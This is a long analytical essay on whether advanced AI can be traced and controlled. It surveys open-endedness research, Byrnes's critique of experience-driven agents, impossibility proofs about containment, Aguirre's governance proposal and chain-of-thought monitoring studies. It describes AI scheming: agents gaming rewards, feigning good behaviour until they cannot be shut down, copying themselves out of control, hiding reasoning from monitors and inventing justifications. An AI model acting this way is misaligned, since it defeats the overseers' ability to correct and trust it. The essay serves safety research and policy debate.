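The numbers increase along each row, which indicates novelty, and decrease down each column, which indicates learnability. In an endlessly open-ended system, both patterns would continue forever, but real systems tend to reach a limit. For example, the novelty of AdA, an agent that learned a huge variety of tasks in a simulated world, began to level off after about a month of training.

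A television showing random static fails the test. A viewer can't predict the individual dots but soon learns how often each shade appears. After that there is nothing more to learn, so the rows of the table would become flat. A television that keeps switching at random between unrelated kinds of static might go on surprising the viewer, but watching the earlier channels would not help the viewer predict the next one, so the columns would not fall.

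The learnability condition also rules out output that stays incomprehensible. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an average Go player watching AlphaZero improve until its style becomes so strange that the player can no longer learn from it. AlphaZero is then no longer open-ended for that player, though it may be for an expert. They expect superhuman intelligence to be "interesting to humans only as far as humans can learn to understand it". They also say that nobody should be trying to build an open-ended system that its human observers can't follow, because it would be neither safe nor useful. Their view is a version of the claim that advanced AI must be unpredictable, with the added requirement that people be able to learn to understand what it produces.

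Meeting the definition does not guarantee full traceability, however. The definition measures whether people get better at predicting, which they can do without understanding why something works, as when professional Go players copied AlphaGo's openings. It also applies to what a system produces, not how the system found it. A laboratory could likewise publish papers that teach readers a great deal while keeping its methods secret. Nor does the definition account for harm, so a system that designed ever deadlier poisons would meet it if each poison taught chemists something new.

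The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its definition can support. Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman system must, by definition, do a wide range of things better than anyone can, so it must keep finding solutions that are new to people. That is a reason to expect novelty, but not learnability. A system too far ahead for any person to learn from would not meet the definition, though it would be no less intelligent. The researchers acknowledge that such a system might still be open-ended from its own point of view. Designers would therefore have to aim for learnability, and Hughes and colleagues suggest building systems whose goal is to teach their observers.

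In a 2025 talk that Air Street Press describes in *2025 is the year of open-endedness*, Hughes presented this kind of learnable novelty as what drives AI science. He wants AI to define problems as well as solve them. Such a system would answer Deutsch's complaint that people still choose the problems, but it would also make oversight harder. Someone who asks for a malaria vaccine knows roughly what kind of result to expect and which experts should examine it. If the system picks its own problems, the overseer knows neither in advance.

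### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues explain why open-ended systems are hard to steer by distinguishing three things that designers might easily treat as one. The *ideal objective* is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are what the search process rewards. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents try to get, if they can learn.

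Evolution shows how much a designer's aim, the explicit incentive, and what the resulting agents want can differ. Suppose someone had set evolution running to produce beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that aim. The agents it produced want other things, such as food and sex. These wants once led fairly reliably to survival and reproduction, but people now use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

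In directed search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. A designer who wants a program to recognise tumours rewards it for recognising tumours. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. If the results are bad, the designer has to change the conditions and run the process again instead of just correcting the score, and a small change at the start may have large effects much later. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy.

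According to the paper, not every gap between the levels is bad. People can reflect on the desires evolution gave them and pursue justice or art instead of having as many children as possible, and the paper suggests that nearly everything of moral worth came from this freedom. A designer might even want an AI to outgrow its incentives in the same way. But humanity would count as an alignment failure if evolution were a designer with goals, so the example gives no assurance that an AI would outgrow its incentives in a direction people like.

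The paper illustrates the choice between freedom and control by comparing two societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. The controlled society would probably make much slower progress, while the free one might also discover and publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't say which is better, or what balance between the two would be best.

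The comparison supports giving AI latitude in how it thinks, but not letting it think in ways people can't trace. The free society is creative partly because its scientists can read one another's work, and secrecy is part of what holds the other society back.

Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a later experiment produced tame foxes in 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for. The breeders could choose which animals reproduced in every generation, while nobody could control which toads did after their release. This suggests keeping an open-ended system where its designers can continue to select. Even then, selecting for friendly behaviour is safe only if they can tell real friendliness from pretence.

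Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a while, splitting it into several copies with different random choices, and measuring how far the copies drift apart. They also propose having a program search for as many new ways as possible for a robot to move, without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This would be a small test of Deutsch's worry that closing off some ideas closes off others that people need. If the program found nearly as many useful movements with the restriction as without it, the restriction would have done little harm.

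### Whether experience-driven agents can be steered

Silver and Sutton concede that their programme will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop thinking in human ways may be harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. Because an agent has to wait for the results of real experiments, such as drug trials, it might not be able to improve itself very quickly.

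They propose steering such agents by making the reward adjustable. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might build a reward out of the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user then reports how satisfied he or she is, and the network adjusts the mixture. They say people could use this feedback to correct an agent that was making too many paper clips before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

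Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the most detailed reply. Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents good motives, agrees that the most powerful future AI will learn from experience. He disagrees that anyone knows how to make it care about people. His argument has four main parts:

1. **The agent can earn the reward in ways nobody wanted.** It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. Asking for feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent could also force the user to give good feedback.
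2. **The agent may not even pursue the reward.** Like AlphaGo, it chooses plans using a learned estimate of their value. The estimate is based on past experience, so it may be badly wrong about a truly new plan. Training can correct it afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself to computers outside its developers' control.
3. **Trial and error eventually stops working.** Today developers see an agent misbehave, turn it off, change something and try again. An agent that is good enough at planning will foresee this and behave well until nobody can turn it off.
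4. **Adjusting the reward doesn't help if every available reward is dangerous.** Byrnes imagines a system that can mix 100 different signals in any proportion, and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Byrnes also thinks that language models pick up human habits as well as knowledge by imitating human text. These habits include ordinary kindness, so when a model seems kind, that is some evidence that it is. An agent that learned only from experience would not pick up these habits. It might learn exactly what people feel and use that knowledge only to pursue its own goals. If Byrnes is right, Silver's plan to do without human data would remove a source of decent behaviour as well as a limit on performance.

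The first part of the argument is well supported. Byrnes cites an agent in a boat-racing game that scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. The third part concerns agents more capable than any that existed when he wrote, so it rests on reasoning about how they would plan. His argument shows that nothing in Silver and Sutton's proposal would reliably make such an agent care about people. It doesn't show how often one might come to care anyway, so it doesn't establish his stronger claim that, without new techniques, people could be "all-but-certain" that a friendly-seeming agent of this kind was only pretending. But if people could not correct the agent later, they would need a reason to trust it beforehand, and the proposal doesn't provide one.

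A commenter on the post suggested that developers may not be able to make agents very capable without stopping them from gaming their rewards. Byrnes replied that the usual trial and error will fix flagrant lying and cheating, but he doesn't expect it to solve the deeper problem. An agent that schemes clumsily will produce warning signs, and he thinks developers will train those signs away and congratulate themselves.

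Following an agent's reasoning would help most with the third part of Byrnes's argument. Developers who could see an agent planning to behave well until it was out of reach could stop it first. This makes Silver and Sutton's concession about interpretability more serious than their brief mention of it suggests. Seeing the plan would help only if developers responded by stopping or redesigning the agent, because training it until the visible plotting disappeared might teach it to hide the plotting. Continual learning is another difficulty because the agent may change after people examine it. Byrnes's follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), treats open-ended autonomous learning as a source of severe alignment problems in its own right.

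One possible remedy is to reward agents only for short-term results, which would give them less reason to scheme. Byrnes points to MONA, a method from other researchers at DeepMind, which trains an agent to look only one step ahead and relies on an overseer to judge where each step will lead. The MONA researchers see effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton see them as a benefit. Byrnes thinks both are right, and calls the danger and the benefit "two sides of the same coin". He finds MONA too limiting because he believes general intelligence probably requires long-term goals. He also believes some reward would produce an agent that was both compassionate and superhumanly capable, but says nobody has found it yet.

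## The view that what cannot be traced cannot be controlled

Byrnes distrusts agents that learn from experience because nobody knows how to give them good motives. Others think any system much cleverer than its overseers would escape their control, however it learned. They agree with Deutsch, Silver and Sutton that such a system would have ideas nobody could foresee, but conclude that nobody should build one. Aguirre (2025) asks in *Keep the Future Human*, "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

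Two formal arguments support this view. According to one, nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own. According to the other, no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will do harm.

### Predicting a smarter mind

Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can fully predict a superintelligence rests on the point that anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions. People call this Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would play could play at least as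 well by copying it, so its programmers had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a program that played better than they did.

Arbital includes two conditions that Yampolskiy's short proof leaves out. The domain has to be too complicated for perfect play, since anyone who knows the best moves in noughts and crosses can predict a perfect player. The person also has to predict without a machine's help. A commenter on the entry points out that someone could, in principle, work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Someone with a second copy of the program could do this in moments and know every move in advance, even if they were a poor chess player.

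A more important limit for oversight is that the proof covers only prediction from scratch. An overseer who reads a system's plan beforehand can predict its next action even if the overseer could not have come up with the plan. But reading the plan helps only if the system goes on to follow it.

Ilya Sutskever has applied the same idea to the successors of today's language models. In December 2024, at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he said that the more a system reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes. Reuters explained that a system reasoning through millions of options may reach an outcome that is not obvious to anyone. In RNZ's copy of the Reuters report (2024), Sutskever also says that the best chess programs are unpredictable even to the best human players. He offered no proof, and he did not conclude that nobody should build such systems. Earlier that year he had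 co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

### Knowing the outcome but not the steps

Chess also shows that people can know some things about a mind smarter than their own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to explain how a spectator can expect a chess program to win without knowing its next move.

Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you estimate the probability of every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You are equally unsure what either player will do next, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized and your prospects get worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You can therefore become more confident of the outcome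 as a player gets stronger, even as its moves become harder to predict.

People can make this kind of prediction only if they know the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written down what counted as winning. Nobody writes down a language model's goals like that. Training shapes them, and as the example of evolution shows, a process that rewards one thing can produce agents that pursue another. Someone who knows only that a system is very good at achieving its goals can predict that it will succeed, but not whether people will like the result.

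Knowing a system's goal isn't enough if the steps it takes can do harm. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. Chess moves can't hurt anyone, but a system told to make a company profitable might do so through fraud. The company's owner could correctly predict the profit and still have good reason to stop the system.

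People can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could tell that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Similarly, more resources help with almost any goal, and a switched-off agent can achieve very little. Aguirre therefore expects any highly competent agent to seek power and resist being shut down.

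The case against building a superintelligence relies partly on predicting what it would do, so people who make this case can't also say that it would be completely unknowable. They have to say that its general tendencies would be dangerous and that people would not know the details of its plans well enough to stop it. They can say both without contradiction, because the predictions are broad and the ignorance is about details.

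Knowledge of physics might help people stop a superintelligence, because no amount of intelligence lets an agent do what is physically impossible. For example, chemistry gives good reason to think that even a superintelligence could not turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Yampolskiy quotes the objection that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, and that our generation is unlikely to be the first to know the true laws of the universe. This comparison is a good reason not to rely on a physical barrier just because nobody can think of a way around it. It gives less reason to doubt well-tested laws, which later discoveries have usually refined without making everything possible.

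### Harm and the halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. The *halting problem* is to find a single procedure that takes any program and its input and correctly determines, in a finite time, whether the program will finish. Running the program can show that it finishes but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

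Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a procedure existed, called Halt, someone could write a program that applies Halt to the program's own code, then loops forever if Halt predicts that it will finish and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt would be wrong about this program either way, so it could not be right about every program.

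Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to show that no procedure can detect every harmful program. Their proof turns a harm detector into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and its input and always works out correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and input *I*. The aim is to find out whether *T* finishes when it runs on *I*.
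3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if *T* finishes. It is therefore harmful if *T* finishes and harmless if *T* runs forever.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", *T* finishes. If the answer is "harmless", *T* runs forever.
6. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can, Harm does not exist.

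*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a concrete case. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program checks these even numbers in order and opens a safe if it finds an exception. The safe will stay shut forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran a version of this program for a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. That does not prove it always will. A similar program that looked for a square of at least one million found one at step 1,001.

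The proof concerns all possible programs, so Alfonseca and colleagues need a further assumption to apply it to a superintelligence. They assume that such a system must be able to simulate any program on any input, because it has to deal with problems as complicated as the world itself. If so, they argue, guaranteeing that the system was harmless would require being able to guarantee that any program was harmless.

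### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The main reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. It accepts the theorem but points out that engineers need to know about the program they are building, not about every program. People have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can settle every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Even the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture would be provably safe if someone proved the conjecture.

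CSER also rejects the further assumption. It argues that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that a useful AI would mostly choose programs likely to finish and help with its task. It adds that people can also carry out any computation with pencil and paper, but this does not make their behaviour unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not operate under such restrictions.

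But their own proof shows that a system can run arbitrary programs safely. In step 3, *T* can be any program, and it harms nobody because it runs in isolation. The danger comes from what HaltHarm does afterwards. Designers might therefore be able to leave a system's thinking unrestricted and prove something about the much smaller part that connects its thinking to the world.

A program that hunts for mathematical proofs is a simple example. It has two parts, a searcher and a checker, and works like this:

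1. The searcher receives a mathematical statement and has an hour to look for a proof in any way it likes.
2. It hands over one file, which may or may not contain a proof.
3. The checker goes through the file and accepts it only if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines.
4. If the checker accepts the file, the program prints the statement. Otherwise it prints "no proof found".

It is easy to prove that this program never prints a statement that the checker has not accepted. Only the last step prints anything, and it prints the statement only after the checker has accepted the file. The proof does not depend on how the searcher works, so it would hold even if the searcher guessed at random, changed itself, or was a superintelligence whose thoughts nobody could follow. People may not be able to predict whether the searcher will succeed, but they know what the program will print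 in either case. The time limit ensures that it prints something. Without the limit, the program might run forever, but it would still never print an unaccepted statement.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose the same structure for AI in general. A "judge" function checks each of a model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. This works for any model that is certain to finish running. They conclude that developers should build safety guarantees into a system's design instead of verifying an arbitrary system afterwards.

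The guarantee for the proof-hunting program holds only if the searcher has no other way to affect the world and cannot tamper with the checker, and if the checker contains no mistake that a clever searcher could exploit. More fundamentally, the program prints only proved statements, but a proved statement can still be harmful. A theorem about how to defeat a bank's security system would pass the checker as easily as one about triangles. People who propose to check AI output before anyone uses it therefore have to decide what to check it for.

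### How far the guarantees extend

Real computers have limited memory, so they cannot run the unlimited computations in Turing's proof. In principle, anyone can find out everything a finite machine will do by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, explain why this is little help. They study agents made of a language model and a computer on which it can run programs. Suppose such an agent can remember only 20 digits. By their formula, someone who could only observe its responses would, in the worst case, have to test more than 10^20 situations to be sure it was safe. Even with the agent's full description, the worst cases would probably still take impractically long to settle.

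These worst cases may be rare. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, only 1.6% of those he could classify ever performed a forbidden operation, and a test of 128 steps caught all of them. His programs were hard to judge mainly when someone had designed them to be. This is reassuring about ordinary software but less so about a superintelligence, because a system trying to get past its overseers might write programs that their tests would miss. An overseer can refuse any program that does not come with a proof of its safety, as in an existing method called proof-carrying code. The overseer will then reject many safe programs, but an adversary gains nothing by writing one that is hard to judge.

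An AI that rewrites itself is even harder to certify. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they do can be permanently certified as safe, and that such systems are no longer general. He also argues that supervision by another AI doesn't help, because an AI able to audit a general intelligence would itself be one and would need a supervisor too.

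The proof-hunting program is an exception to both claims. Its searcher can change freely, and a simple checker is still enough to supervise its output because checking that output doesn't require understanding the searcher. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as a sacrifice of generality, and he would be right that a system that can only print theorems cannot run a hospital. But this restricts only what the system may do and leaves it as free as before in how it thinks.

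Proving that a particular system is harmless when it acts in the world would require a perfect definition of harm, which nobody has. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that harming people is a single, explicit operation in the system's programming language. Pérez-Acle says that his own forbidden operation is "not a model of harm". Franco and Gershenson think that danger is partly subjective. In their example, Alice and Bob may agree that a program is safe because it affects neither of them, even though it harms Eve. The impossibility theorems hold even if someone has a perfect definition of harm.

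Developers can still prove narrower things, such as that a system cannot send a message without a person's approval. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring a system to do something visible, such as calling an audit program before it acts, because people can confirm that it has done so. Watching the system cannot confirm that it will never do something else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that people can efficiently check an agent's safety over a fixed period, though not indefinitely. These guarantees are useful, but none proves that a general agent will never hurt anyone.

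### Whether to build such systems

People who accept these limits disagree about what to do. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's advice from 2012 that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. Haider also thinks complete control is impossible but concludes that researchers should put their resources into something other than complete containment.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that partial control is not enough, because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. Yampolskiy concedes that people can fully verify a program as simple as one that plays noughts and crosses. He also says that computer scientists normally find out whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, but that nobody has shown whether the problem of controlling advanced AI is solvable.

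It is fair to ask developers for evidence of control, but the impossibility of perfect safety is a poor reason for a ban. A system with a one-in-two chance of killing everyone and one with a one-in-a-trillion chance both fall short of perfect safety. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already use billions of programs without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war. They say that a test for harmful machines could at best have an arbitrarily small error rate, but not zero. They doubt that people would be justified in trusting a superintelligence the way they trust ordinary software. That doubt is reasonable, but it depends on how such a system would probably behave, which the theorem does not address.

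Aguirre, who relies less on proofs, compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not keep up. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which, roughly, a control system needs as many adjustable settings as the thing it controls. This is a good argument against trying to steer everything a superintelligence does, but a weaker one against trying only to block one kind of output, as the simple checker does. Aguirre says only that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and he hopes that very different methods might one day produce a general intelligence with provable safety properties.

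He would still oppose building a superintelligence soon, even if it obeyed its owners. Rival governments would see it as a threat and might attack to stop it, and a few companies could gain enormous power. Better tracing would not solve either problem.

### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre wants governments to prevent AI systems from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He uses "autonomy" to mean acting independently, "generality" to mean the range of things a system can do, and "intelligence" to mean how well it does them. He would allow systems that lack at least one of the three, which he calls "Tool AI", but he thinks those with two would still need careful management.

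| System | High autonomy | High generality | High intelligence | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Existing regulation |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | Yes | Yes | No | Reduced liability |
| Expert system that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Reduced liability |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strictest liability and licensing |

Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Some executives could face criminal charges. Developers could escape the strictest liability by showing that their system lacked one of the properties or that they could control it. Later, a regulator would require licences, and the most powerful systems would need quantitative guarantees of safety before anyone began building them.

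Aguirre would also limit computing power, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. He suggests an initial cap of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training a system, more than anyone had used when he wrote, and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Very few companies make the specialised chips, which could be built to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. China and the United States would first have to decide not to build superintelligence, and an international agreement would then extend the limits to other countries.

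The proposal restricts what systems can do more than how they think. Aguirre allows components that nobody can interpret, provided none is close to AGI and people can monitor how they work together. He wants components to communicate in a form people can understand, even when another form would be more efficient.

Critics often object that a country that stops will fall behind its rivals. Aguirre answers that nobody can win the race, since it would end either in a war or with AI in control. If governments believed this, they would have a reason to stop together, as the United States and the Soviet Union had reason to reduce their nuclear arsenals. But a government that expects to keep control of its AI, or doubts that its rivals would attack, has no such reason, so Aguirre's argument depends on persuading governments that both dangers are real.

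Aguirre also acknowledges that a cap on computing power may not work for long. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, a result that once took 10^27 operations would take about 10^25 five years later. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, which would affect smaller and smaller groups of chips. He expects complaints about privacy and surveillance as well.

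The three properties are also hard to keep apart. Aguirre admits that pushing one of them very far tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Making a system autonomous can be easy. In the agents that Franco and Gershenson describe, the language model only produces text, but once someone connects it to a computer and feeds the results back in, it can run code, browse the web and send messages. Regulators would therefore have to control what people connect to a system as well as the system itself. Aguirre suggests training systems that have little ability to plan ahead or that avoid answering questions about what to do.

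## The view that AI reasoning should stay readable, even at a cost

Aguirre wants AI components to communicate in a form people can understand. Many AI safety researchers similarly want a single model's chain of thought to stay readable, and would give up some performance for it. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take the firmest position in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They wrote after a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems.

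Korbak and colleagues make a milder case in their paper. They ask developers to consider whether their choices in building a model would make its reasoning harder to read. Ilya Sutskever is among the paper's endorsers. He can expect AI to become less predictable and still want people to be able to follow its reasoning.

### Why hard problems bring reasoning into the open

A model may write down its reasoning because it has to, or only because it tends to.

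The need comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in which a result from the top layer can return to the lower layers only as a written token. The text therefore serves as working memory, like the paper on which someone does long division. For example, a model with 100 layers that can each do one step of a calculation can do at most 100 steps in sequence before it has to write a token. If a problem takes 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the model has to write at least nine tokens along the way. If the steps don't depend on one another, it may be able to do many of them at once without writing anything.

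This shows that some information must pass through the text, but not that anyone can read it. A model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think today's models mostly use words as people do because they first learned from human text. A system built without human data, as Silver proposes, would not start out using words this way.

Models also tend to write down reasoning that they could have done without writing it out. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer, not its chain of thought, so the model has little direct incentive to make its reasoning look harmless. Models that were about to cheat have written "Let's hack". Another model was tricked into transferring money, and wrote that it was doing so because of instructions on a web page. An automated monitor can flag such text, and the developer can then block the action or have a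 person review it.

Korbak and colleagues don't know how many of these cases came from need and how many from habit. The difference matters because a model that detects that someone is reading its reasoning might drop the habit, but it would still need working memory.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought helps most against schemes that take long planning, such as a model secretly copying itself to outside computers, because the model needs the written text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions take little thought. An agent with access to a hospital's records, for example, could delete them without an elaborate plan. A model might also write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, and as models improve they can do more without writing. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the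 harmful reasoning without writing it down.

### Whether the text shows what moved the model

Readable text would be much less useful if it left out the model's real reasons. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Exame (2026) describes an April 2025 test of faithfulness in which Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often invented justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

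The figures may be low partly because the hints were too easy. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a closely related Anthropic test in which one hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. A model can use that hint without writing anything about it. METR created 131 clues, some of which took work to decipher. In one, the answer was the length of a phrase plus 4,002. METR paired the clues with maths problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer meant the model had almost certainly used the clue.

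The results were much better when the models needed a chain of thought to use the clues. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR accepted reasoning that either mentioned the clue or showed how the model used it. In one of its illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The claim about the dream is false, but the reader can still see the calculation. Under the stricter standard, which required mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were hard.

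METR also had another model read the chains of thought, without seeing the clues, and judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not. If 100 of 100,000 runs involved misbehaviour, a monitor with these error rates would catch about 99 of them but also raise about 3,800 false alarms. A developer could tolerate this if each alarm only meant having the model try again, but not if a person had to investigate each one. The clues were only stand-ins for harmful plans, so the experiment is better evidence about models doing hard work than about models trying to deceive.

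Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test because a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. According to Exame, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, at least for some models. This makes the 25% and 39% figures less alarming, but not the invented justifications in Anthropic's further experiment.

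Some researchers still take a model's written reasoning at face value. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

For oversight, a chain of thought that helps a monitor notice misbehaviour matters more than a faithful one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that evidence for one of these properties does not establish the other. They asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code, then had a jury of three other models grade the analyses. The jury could see the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. It graded the main model's analyses correctly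 42% of the time, whereas marking every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

In one case, a model argued that special characters marking the end of a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this argument, although the flaw did not exist because all the functions involved stop at the same character. Li and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity and found some evidence, though not strong, that its written reasoning was connected to its answers. The reasoning may have been too hard for the jury to judge, so the jury's failure doesn't show that the text was unfaithful.

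In their other study, Li and colleagues told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. In all 22 test cases, a monitor correctly identified whether this had changed the model's answer. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer would have done just as well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the chain of thought was faithful or even useful. They want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to specify which links between the model's computation, its text, its answer and the monitor's verdict were tested and which were only assumed.

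Readable reasoning can help with oversight even if it isn't fully faithful, just as a suspect's diary can help the police even if it leaves things out. But the case for keeping it readable depends on evidence that monitors do better with the text than without it, and they don't always. In a British test, a monitor missed more of the violations by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it could read the model's full reasoning as well as its actions.

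### Norms and disclosure

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose readable reasoning by changing how they train models or by adopting designs that reason in latent form. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in the reports that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a model's reasoning became harder to read during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier version. They would, however, accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in the model's behavior.

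The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, recommended four norms in January 2026:

- Develop standard tests of monitorability and publish the results.
- All else equal, don't train chains of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internal workings.
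- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and designs.

The Forum doesn't recommend publishing the chains of thought themselves, because public scrutiny might push developers to tidy them up. Overseers inside the company could then read the reasoning, and everyone else would have to rely on test results.

The words "all else equal" weaken the norm about designs, because developers usually adopt a new design when it is faster, cheaper or more capable. The Forum comes closer to accepting a loss of capability when it says that developers might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. That choice is easy, and the Forum doesn't say what developers should do if the change would make the model much more capable. It also says that other considerations may override its advice.

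Outsiders can't judge how companies make such choices without knowing what designs they are considering. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore asks them to disclose three kinds of information:

- **How much latent reasoning their designs allow.** Companies would report opaque serial depth, perhaps as a multiple of the depth of a publicly available model. A third party would verify the figures. It would not have to see the designs, but could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements.
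- **How monitorable their models are.** About every six months, companies would share their evidence. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets.
- **How they trade performance against monitorability.** Each company would publish a policy that explained which designs it considered risky and what evidence would show that such a design was acceptable after all. It would also give a rough idea of how much it was investing in these designs.

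The disclosures would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, including prototypes that only the company's own researchers use. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that a company can abandon a design more easily at the prototype stage than after building products around it.

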